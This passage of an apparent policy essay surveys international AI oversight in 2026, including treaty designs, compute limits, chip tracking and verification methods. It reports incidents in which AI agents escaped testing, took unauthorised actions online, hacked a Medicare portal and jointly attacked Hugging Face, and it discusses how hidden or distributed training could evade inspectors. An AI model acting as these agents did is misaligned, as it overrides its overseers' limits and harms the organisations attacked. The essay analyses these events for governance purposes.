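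On 9 September Anthropic announced a fourth case, which its original search of 141,000 transcripts had missed. It then searched 481 million and found no more, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Governments and other companies cannot check this, because only Anthropic has the records. They cannot check OpenAI's review either, for the same reason. The incidents at both companies became public because staff chose to look for them and executives chose to publish the findings.

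Governments could read about the three original cases by 30 July. The follow-up was private, as it had been at OpenAI. Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR eight weeks, which the two can extend. It also gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and permission to hear confidential information from employees. This is a more serious investigation than the six-day one at OpenAI, and Anthropic deserves some credit for that. But METR got these terms because Anthropic was willing to offer them, and another developer could offer two days or none.

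An AI safety institute discovered one incident in the summer of 2026, during its own test. On 4 August the British institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access and were running it without its usual safeguards against hacking.

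The institute reported the incident promptly, whereas OpenAI did not do so with Medicare. But the case shows that testing a model can itself be dangerous, because testing how well it can hack means letting it hack something. Nuclear inspectors hardly have to consider this problem, since weighing plutonium does not make it more likely to explode. A government that gives its testers a legal right to access the most dangerous models with the safeguards off would also have to make sure that somebody inspects the testers.

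### California goes to court

The strongest official response came from a prosecutor, California attorney general Rob Bonta, who used laws that have nothing to do with AI. He announced an investigation of OpenAI in September and subpoenaed the company on the 30th, the day after its president signed the accord at the White House. He sued OpenAI on 16 November.

Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices, under a state law against unfair competition, and of creating a public nuisance, which means interfering with rights a whole community shares. He did not base the case on SB 53. The complaint describes the Hugging Face attack as "entirely foreseeable" (Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports it had published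 and the safeguards it had strengthened (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

OpenAI is right that the problem is common, as Anthropic's four cases show. That would be a poor defence if the state can prove deception, because that charge concerns what OpenAI told people about its own precautions. The nuisance claim is harder to predict because judges have no experience applying nuisance law to research agents that escape from a test, though they have applied it to polluted rivers and blocked roads for centuries.

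The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If the court counted one violation for each of the 80 or so incidents in the complaint, the total would be about $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be vastly higher if the court counted each person whom OpenAI had misled. Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged practices. The most important request for oversight is a court order requiring OpenAI to stop those practices. No AI safety institute could issue such an order, and a company that disobeyed one would be in contempt of court.

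A lawsuit is a slow remedy. Four months passed between the attack and the complaint, and a trial could take years, during which OpenAI will develop several more generations of models. The judge will also have to decide what counts as safe testing, with no technical agency to set the standard. OpenAI itself has asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

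The investigation has already produced information that OpenAI had not disclosed voluntarily. The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to state investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company had told the public about 27.

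## Designs for an agency with inspectors

No regulator or court can inspect data centres in both California and China, or stop a training run in either place because the model might be too dangerous. The most detailed design for a body that could is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. Scher and colleagues believe that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe and that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is unacceptable. The treaty would therefore halt the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. People could keep using existing models, and companies could still develop specialised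 ones for medicine or self-driving cars.

The draft deals with the problem of defining dangerous AI much as Baruch dealt with dangerous nuclear plants. It sets numerical limits, and anyone who exceeds them without permission is presumed to be building superintelligence, whatever they say they are doing.

### The MIRI agreement

An Executive Council would run the agreement, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. It would decide by consensus, so either country could block any decision. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body would employ the specialists, under a director-general with a four-year term. The director-general could change a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both countries approved it.

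Other states could join the agreement, and the Council could admit more members. Scher and colleagues start with the United States and China because these two countries do most of the frontier development and a small council can act quickly. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training, meaning further training of a finished model, above 10^23 FLOP. Runs below those limits but above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who would see the code and data beforehand and allow only methods on an approved list. The technical body could demand copies of the model during training and order a pause if it looked dangerous. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission.

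These limits are strict. Google trained PaLM in 2022 with two and a half times the compute the main ban allows, and the EU's threshold for systemic risk is ten times as high as the ban's. By the middle of 2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the ban's limit. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses, and they chose low ones because nobody can predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do.

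To enforce the limits, the agency would track chips. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 training chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared facility. Each government would register the location, type and number of the chips, update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Even a broken chip would count until inspectors had supervised its destruction. The agency would also monitor chip factories, so that new chips were registered immediately.

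The largest cluster that can stay off the register therefore has the computing power of exactly 16 H100s. An H100 can perform 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or about twice as many 8-bit ones, which are less precise. Scher and colleagues assume that a developer trains with 8-bit numbers and gets 50 per cent of the maximum speed. Each chip then does 990 trillion useful operations a second, and 16 of them do about 1.6 × 10^16. The table also shows a more cautious case, with 16-bit numbers and 40 per cent of the maximum speed.

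| Limit | FLOP | 16 H100s, 8-bit, 50 per cent | 16 H100s, 16-bit, 40 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval and monitoring | 10^22 | 7 days | 18 days |
| Ban on post-training | 10^23 | 73 days | 6 months |
| Ban on training | 10^24 | 2 years | 5 years |

A small company could therefore break the first rule in a week using chips it had no duty to register. Breaking the main ban with them would take at least two years, which Scher and colleagues call "somewhat impractical". A patient violator could still do it, but by then the chips would be old and someone might have revealed the violation.

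If a government suspected a hidden site, it could ask the Council for a challenge inspection. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year unless the Council changed the limit.

The Council must agree to each inspection unanimously, so China or the United States could veto an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as their model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. To address the veto problem, they propose that the United States and China each run a separate verification effort with their own satellites and spies, and that the technical body be required to give both countries everything it learns. That might satisfy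 those two countries, but a country without much of an intelligence service would have to trust one of them.

The draft also bans or controls research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, or that would lead to better AI chips. To check compliance, governments would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, but they admit that a few people working on an unusual approach with ordinary computers could be hard to find. Goertzel and Pitt's problem of definition also applies here. A better way to train a medical model may work equally well for a general one, and an official would have to decide whether the work counted as medical or general-purpose research.

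Countries that broke the rules could face extra monitoring, sanctions or the loss of their chips. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence could take "Protective Actions", including sabotage and military strikes on data centres, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. The Council would review each action, afterwards if necessary. A country could leave with a year's notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment.

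On paper, the agency and its members would have all five powers that oversight requires. But the draft cites the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent, and inspectors lost access to the bombed sites because of those strikes. A strike on a data centre might destroy the chips and leave inspectors unable to find out where the model had gone.

### Plan A and public research

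*AI 2040*, by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes a different bargain between the same two countries. Its scenario, called Plan A, is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders in the meantime.

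Plan A would publish the dangerous research that MIRI would stop. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) explains that everyone could see anything that one AI researcher could see, such as training code or a model's design, and could run the same experiments. If a government disliked what it saw, it would raise the matter and the countries might agree on a ban.

This makes verification easier, because a laboratory that publishes everything doesn't have to prove it has stopped some secret line of work. It might also have helped with the Hugging Face attack, since outsiders could have examined OpenAI's research prototype before it escaped from its test. But a company would have to give up its trade secrets, and a government could still run a laboratory that published nothing.

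In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, one critic argued that open research would probably lead to an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make limits on giant data centres useless. The critic wanted to confine advanced research to people with security clearances, and to station Chinese officials permanently in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that restricting what researchers could say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, although he was open to such restrictions if governments could limit that harm. Another participant argued that secrecy would not solve the problem, because Washington and Beijing would both know the algorithm and each could run it without telling the other.

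Plan A's partial answer is to hold back better algorithms and let progress come mostly from adding chips. A covert project could get a leaked algorithm in an afternoon, but it couldn't get a hundred million chips that way. One branch of the scenario gives a covert project about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of some 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. By the calculation above, such a project could exceed MIRI's main ban in about half an hour. In Plan A it would still be far behind the public projects, so it would matter less, though how much less is unclear. According to *Additional research for Plan A*, members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

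In the scenario, countries also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", a term adapted from nuclear strategy. Scher and colleagues mention a similar option, in which American and Chinese officials would install switches in each other's data centres that could permanently shut off the chips. They left it out of their draft because they wanted to keep such threats to a minimum.

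### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI*, a 2023 plan by Robert Trager and eleven co-authors, would let development continue under supervision. An international organisation would set standards and certify countries whose regulators enforced them. National regulators would still deal with the companies. Certified countries could refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, as Ho and colleagues also suggested, and could refuse to sell those countries AI chips.

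This design would be much easier to set up than the MIRI agreement. Inspectors would mostly check whether a regulator was doing its job, and enforcement would not require bombing. But the design covers only civilian AI, so a military project could continue outside it.

Scher and colleagues reject licensing for a more basic reason. They write that nobody, "including regulators or an international standards body", knows how to make advanced AI share human values, so a licence for superintelligence would certify something that no official could check. This argument seems right for superintelligence if one accepts their view of the risk, but it is less convincing for the models of 2026, because testers can measure some dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and a regulator could require better safeguards without explaining everything inside the model. Certification could also begin before governments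 agreed that a halt was necessary.

### Finding the chips

All these designs depend to some extent on knowing where the chips are. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), by the United Nations' scientific advisers, explains that chips are the best thing to look for because the compute used to train frontier AI had roughly doubled every six months over the previous decade, and because large data centres are easier to monitor than data or algorithms.

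Smaller clusters are easier to hide. The table combines Scher and colleagues' timetable, their estimates of how hard clusters are to find, and the power use of each H100, which is 700 watts. The times again assume 8-bit training at 50 per cent utilisation.

| H100-equivalents in one place | Power for the chips alone | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for registration | How easy to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
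| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 3 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 28 hours | Day 1 | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 4 months | Day 100 | Getting difficult |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | Year 2 | Difficult |

Satellites can detect the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines of the two largest sizes of cluster. Inspectors could also visit sites that have a legitimate reason to use a lot of electricity, such as aluminium smelters, to check that they aren't hiding chips. Sixteen H100s use only about as much power as a home charger for an electric car, so satellites can't detect them. To find clusters that small, governments would have to rely on sales records, informers and interviews with the technicians who install the equipment. The treaty text gives states 120 days to register every covered cluster, but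 the timetable in its appendix allows two years for the smallest, which seems more realistic.

Sales records have gaps too. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 of them, gathered in one place, could do enough computation in an afternoon to exceed the main ban's limit. Scher and colleagues therefore reject the easier plan of registering only new chips.

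Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider how a determined government might evade inspection. Inspectors would struggle to find a data centre that was underwater or otherwise hidden by people good at keeping secrets. A government might also hide a room inside a declared data centre, much as Iraq did secret work in parts of Tuwaitha that safeguards inspectors never visited. Checks during construction could help inspectors find such a room, and suppliers of cooling and other specialised equipment might reveal an undeclared site.

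A secret state project would also need a lot of people, some of whom might report it. Unlike nuclear safeguards, the MIRI draft offers whistleblowers protection from retaliation and asylum for themselves and their families. Nobody can predict how many would come forward, especially from a country that might punish the relatives they left behind.

### Getting round the limits

Better algorithms are the most serious threat to limits based on compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If this continued, an unmonitored training run of 10^22 FLOP could, in a little more than four years, match a run of 10^24 FLOP today. A single discovery can also produce about two years' worth of such progress at once. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed roughly sevenfold.

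If the agency lowered its limits every year, it would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could do that and think it would be wrong to try, which is why they would restrict research. The limits in their draft are also becoming less strict as training gets more efficient. If training efficiency triples each year, by November 2026 a run at the main limit could achieve what took 3 × 10^24 FLOP when they published. That is about the amount used to train DeepSeek-V3, which they had described as near the state of the art.

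Developers could also evade inspection by spreading training across several sites. Someone could buy twenty clusters of 16 H100s for about $10 million in total and put each in a different building. If the clusters worked together perfectly, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in five weeks. If slow connections between them wasted nine-tenths of their computing power, they would still need only a year.

Developers have already used this approach on a smaller scale to train Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. About twenty groups of machines exchanged heavily compressed updates every 30 steps. A frontier data centre can hold hundreds of times more chips than the twenty hidden clusters would, and Covenant-72B is far below the frontier, but the MIRI limit is also far below it.

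Scher and colleagues would treat clusters that work together as a single cluster, however far apart they are, and ban research on methods designed for linking distant clusters. The first rule would make a cluster split across twenty buildings illegal, but it would do little to help an inspector find the buildings, because each one's electricity bill would look ordinary.

Models that anyone can download are a different problem, because they let a violator start from a finished product. The draft cannot take them back and can only limit further training, and 16 unregistered chips could reach that limit in 73 days. People could also run such models without changing them. According to Scher and colleagues, the models that existed in August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That assumption is much less safe after 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's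 agents cooperated in an attack nobody had asked for. If a model can do useful AI research, inspectors have to monitor what people use it for as well as what they train. The designers say this would be more invasive, and give it as a reason for stopping early.

### Checking what the chips are doing

A registered data centre might run an existing chatbot during an inspection and train a forbidden model at night. Inspectors therefore need to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model). Some methods for doing this are much further developed than others.

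| Method | What it could establish | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, electricity data and sales records | Where large clusters are | In use for other purposes |
| Guards at the entrances, and cameras | Whether anyone has moved or added chips | Equipment exists; needs joint access |
| Attestation, a digital proof of identity | Whether a chip is genuine | Exists |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | That large training runs would be impractical | Hardware exists; better algorithms may weaken it |
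| Recording traffic and repeating a sample of the work | Whether the chips did what the operator declared | Pilot on one rack |
| Tamper-resistant chips that report or limit their own use | Compliance from a distance | Still to be built |
| Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement without revealing the data behind it | Compliance without exposing secrets | Not yet mature enough |

Monitoring the perimeter of data centres is the method closest to ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rates it as highly feasible in under two years, because data centres already have fences and cameras, and the United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other's missile factories in a similar way. Scher also helped write the MIRI agreement, so this is not an independent assessment of it. The talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a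 Data Center Security Property* describes attestation, which already lets chips prove to a third party that they are real Nvidia products, but a genuine chip can still be used to train a forbidden model.

Slow connections would make that harder. In ordinary training, groups of chips exchange large updates every few seconds, whereas a chatbot mostly sends and receives text. If inspectors limited each rack of chips to 10 megabytes a second, a full update for a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte per parameter, would take 28 hours to send. Compression of the kind used for Covenant-72B would cut this considerably, so the limit would slow training but not rule it out.

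The most promising way to catch a lie is to repeat some of the work. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes how inspectors could do this without a chip that both countries trust. Devices on the cables copy the traffic going in and out. The operator commits to a record of that traffic before knowing which parts the inspectors will check. The inspectors then rerun a random sample of the work on separate, isolated machines.

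Inspectors can detect cheating by checking a small sample of records. If they check one record in every 10,000 and an operator has falsified 50,000 of them, the chance that they miss every false one is less than 1 per cent. But innocent differences between two runs could look like cheating. A reader of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* worried that automated inspectors would raise so many false alarms that a cheat could persuade people to ignore the true ones. In the discussion that followed, training across several data centres, where information legitimately passes between buildings, was described as a "tricky edge case".

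Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot of this kind of system on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo builds such equipment, so it has an interest in the result, but it acknowledges that several parts are still in development. Monitoring one rack is also much easier than monitoring a data centre with 100,000 chips and an operator who is trying to cheat.

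Tamper-resistant chips are further off. In 2024 Aarne and co-authors estimated that chips able to withstand tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop. More than a year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and thought it would still take two to five years from then. In the meantime, they would keep inspectors in the building. If the inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to turn the chips off.

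Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance*, concluding that countries could verify compliance with rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, even on pessimistic technical and political assumptions. Some agreements would need only existing hardware, while others would need large investments in purpose-built equipment. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that verification is impossible, but it does not cover undeclared clusters, because even perfect equipment can monitor only the hardware it is attached to.

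### Surveillance and concentrated power

Shulman and Armstrong expected an AGI agreement to require very intrusive monitoring of scientists and computers. MIRI's designers largely accept this. Inspectors would see training data, which can include medical records and trade secrets, though they could not take copies away. Thousands of researchers would have to account for their work, and governments could punish some of them for publishing it.

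Scher and colleagues concede that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers, but argue that the alternative is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in the world. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. Their comparison is strong if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, people would live under the surveillance for decades to prevent something that was not imminent.

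Involving several countries is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because at first there would be only two, the United States and China, and they could amend the agreement without anyone else's consent. Countries that refused to join could not buy AI chips, and a member could attack their data centres. Other governments might reasonably ask why they should trust the two powers whose race had caused the problem.

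The AI Futures Project also worries that a small group of people could control superintelligence, but it would try to prevent this by spreading the technology among many companies and making the research public. That protects people better against a monopoly but less well against terrorists and reckless laboratories, which could also use the research. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple describe a general trade-off in which wide access increases misuse, while tight restrictions can entrench existing inequalities of power. They hope that new hardware will let a developer prove that a model passed its safety tests, or was trained in a permitted way, without revealing anything else. Countries would still have to let inspectors search for hidden chips.

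## The United Nations and the major powers in 2026

The MIRI draft and Plan A both depend on a bargain between the United States and China. In the autumn of 2026 the two governments agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked all countries to work out within a year a common framework for managing AI's risks. Neither step gives anyone the right to inspect a data centre or stop a training run.

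### The panel and the dialogue

Guterres had appointed advisers on AI in 2023 because only member states could create an agency. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, describe how the advisers' final report helped bring about a UN scientific panel and a regular UN dialogue between governments. Their organisation had proposed an international panel to the advisers, so they have some stake in the panel's success.

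The General Assembly created both bodies in August 2025 and gave them modest mandates that exclude military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. They assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI and write one main report a year. The report must be useful to policymakers without telling them what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the yearly meeting where governments, companies and others discuss that report and compare their policies.

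This is close to the scientific commission that Ho and colleagues described in 2023, and Yoshua Bengio's group was already doing similar work. The UN mainly adds wider membership. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the first Dialogue had never taken part in a discussion on AI.

That meeting took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The panel released a preliminary report there, with evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and damage to democratic institutions. Guterres announced a pledge on child safety, a fund for AI, a network to help countries build expertise, and an initiative to make AI's environmental impact more transparent. None of these addressed who may develop a frontier model or on what terms. OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face four days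 after the Dialogue closed.

The panel responded fairly quickly for a body that mainly produces an annual report. By 21 September it had published a brief on how the agents escaped from their test and had warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling". But its job is to assess existing research, and it has no right to see a developer's records. METR read more than a thousand of OpenAI's transcripts because the company let it. The panel must rely on what METR, OpenAI and others choose to publish.

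### September in New York

In September 2026, 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Four years earlier, five delegations had mentioned it. Goertzel and Pitt had expected governments to take AI seriously only after an "AGI Sputnik", and the escaped agents seem to have had something of that effect. Guterres listed runaway AI, climate change and inequality as three existential threats, and in his farewell address he asked for "responsible pacing" of AI.

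On Monday 21 September, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). The next day, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern the technology. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed a call by Norway and Finland for control of frontier models.

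On 23 September, the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France, which held the presidency, called the meeting on the grounds that AI makes dangerous knowledge about hacking, biology and chemistry easier to get. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. These measures would help evaluators but would not give anyone the power to stop a model. The Council could in principle order a halt, as it ordered Iran to halt nuclear work in 2006, but the United States and China, where most frontier development happens, can each veto such an order.

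Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, responded with a list of demands that did not include an international agency. He wanted every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and bar companies that failed basic safety requirements from its market. He also wanted a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable ones. A country can pass such laws without a treaty, but most countries have no frontier developer to license and would have to rely on closing their markets to companies that failed the requirements.

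Guterres leaves office at the end of December. The Council also recommends his successor to the General Assembly, and any permanent member can block a candidate. AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) appeared on 16 September, shortly before world leaders arrived in New York. Anyone campaigning on that platform would need the United States not to object. The winner would still be unable to found an agency, for the reason Guterres gave in 2023.

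Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, made a similar case to the public a day later. They argue that countries have governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland. Ahmet Üzümcü used to run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which in some ways is a closer precedent for AI than the IAEA. The organisation's inspectors deal with private companies whose products are mostly harmless, and any member state can demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another. Scher and colleagues borrowed that procedure for the MIRI draft. Its record is not encouraging, because no country used it in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

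### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November the UN and the government of Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. The organisers had not planned to negotiate an agreement, and they left military AI off the agenda, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). They expected a senior diplomat from the United States and some experts from China.

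At the close, Guterres called on governments to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". It would contain shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. Countries that could not implement all of this alone would get help. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted member states to develop the framework within a year and put credible, independent oversight in place.

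It is hard to tell how much oversight Guterres meant. Three days earlier, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, had said, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", and described it as something countries could use to build up their own safety systems. That could be useful to a government with no testing programme, much as the Network's guidance is. But a transparency requirement is binding only once a legislature or a treaty makes it so, and an independent evaluator can see an unreleased American or Chinese model only if the developer agrees or its government insists. Gill's description does not fit well with Guterres's list, and governments that dislike oversight will presumably prefer Gill's.

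The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity but adopted no framework. The Call to Action urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in poorer countries' ability to build and manage AI. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give every country at least a basic level of computing power, and they urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

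Gill gave a good reason for asking for investment at a safety summit. High-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. Australia is wealthy and has a safety institute, but its government still took almost 36 hours to notice OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach. A country with no response team might not notice such an email at all. The panel added in its brief for the summit that models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many languages. Local testers are best placed to find these problems.

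There is also a political reason, which James Hughes recognized before 2015. Most UN member states have no frontier AI developers, and they want access to AI at least as much as protection from it.

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted something more forceful. An interviewer asked whether an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off the company's models in an emergency. She answered yes to both and said the ability to stop them should be a condition of sale.

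The power to stop an activity is the hardest of the five powers to obtain by treaty. Mottley would get a limited form of it by contract, covering only models that Barbadians had bought. Hugging Face could not have used such a switch, because the agents that attacked it were part of a test that OpenAI was running for itself. A developer might also decline to sell on those terms to a country of fewer than 300,000 people.

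President Macron's version would be harder to refuse. He said in a video message that 18 heads of state and government and 11 leaders of the AI industry had signed the Paris Call for AI Security. He argued that companies should have to accept its principles before selling in a country's market. Ho and colleagues had suggested something similar in 2023, but for countries instead of companies. Eighteen governments acting together could put pressure on a developer, provided they were willing to do without its products.

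### Washington and Beijing

The Trump administration objects to global AI rules in principle. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". At a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump again opposed global regulation that might constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). In October he had announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and put the director of national intelligence in charge. That choice suggests he sees AI largely as a national security matter, which makes him less likely to let foreigners inspect American laboratories.

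The United States has been more willing to talk to China alone. The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 24 September, during President Xi Jinping's visit to the White House, Trump said he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is" and that China did too (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). During the visit, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control.

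Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that the two countries agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold another round of dialogue in November. Before that round, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). China does not belong to the Network, so this could give Chinese and American testers a rare chance to compare methods. They are unlikely to compare models, since the White House did not want even the British institute to see new American models first.

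The channel is the most concrete result so far, but on 17 November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would follow an alert. The rules for infectious diseases, one of Robinson and Üzümcü's precedents, are much more specific. Under the International Health Regulations, a government asks four questions about an outbreak, including whether it is unusual and whether it could spread across borders. If any two answers are yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours.

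Even through a channel with a clear threshold, governments can share only what they know. OpenAI took 54 days to discover that its agent had broken into the Medicare portal, and the United States has no federal law on frontier models that would have required the company to report the break-in to the federal government. China would have learned nothing through the channel during those 54 days, and perhaps nothing afterwards.

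Trump and Xi went a little further in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC that they favoured at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent announced that the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This would cover much more than the 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

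It is unclear which military decisions Trump and Xi agreed should involve humans. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent refers at one point to "any military decisions" and at another to major military operations. The Chinese state news agency's account of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports that Xi asked for coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention a military agreement. Neither country could easily check the other's compliance, since a missile looks the same from outside whether or not a person approved the launch.

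Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The MIRI draft would require China to tell American inspectors where its chips are and how many it has. Chinese officials have less reason to agree to that each time the United States tightens its chip restrictions. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

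Nuclear history offers some encouragement, because it shows that a modest agreement to communicate can come shortly before a larger one. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, and less than two months later they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space. Each could detect those explosions without visiting the other. The treaty left out underground tests, which were harder to tell apart from earthquakes, because the two governments could not agree on inspections. A training run in a hidden data centre is more like an underground test, since it would be hard to identify without an inspection.

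China's government speaks more warmly of international bodies. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. It would mainly promote cooperation and help developing countries benefit from AI, which is closer to the IAEA's work spreading civilian nuclear technology than to its inspections. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up domestic AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.

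That month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called its language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Ian Stewart had made agreement on the threat a condition for joint action. The essay is some evidence that part of the Chinese leadership is coming to share a view already common among American AI researchers, though it does not commit China to accepting foreign inspectors.

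### Old reasons and a newer one

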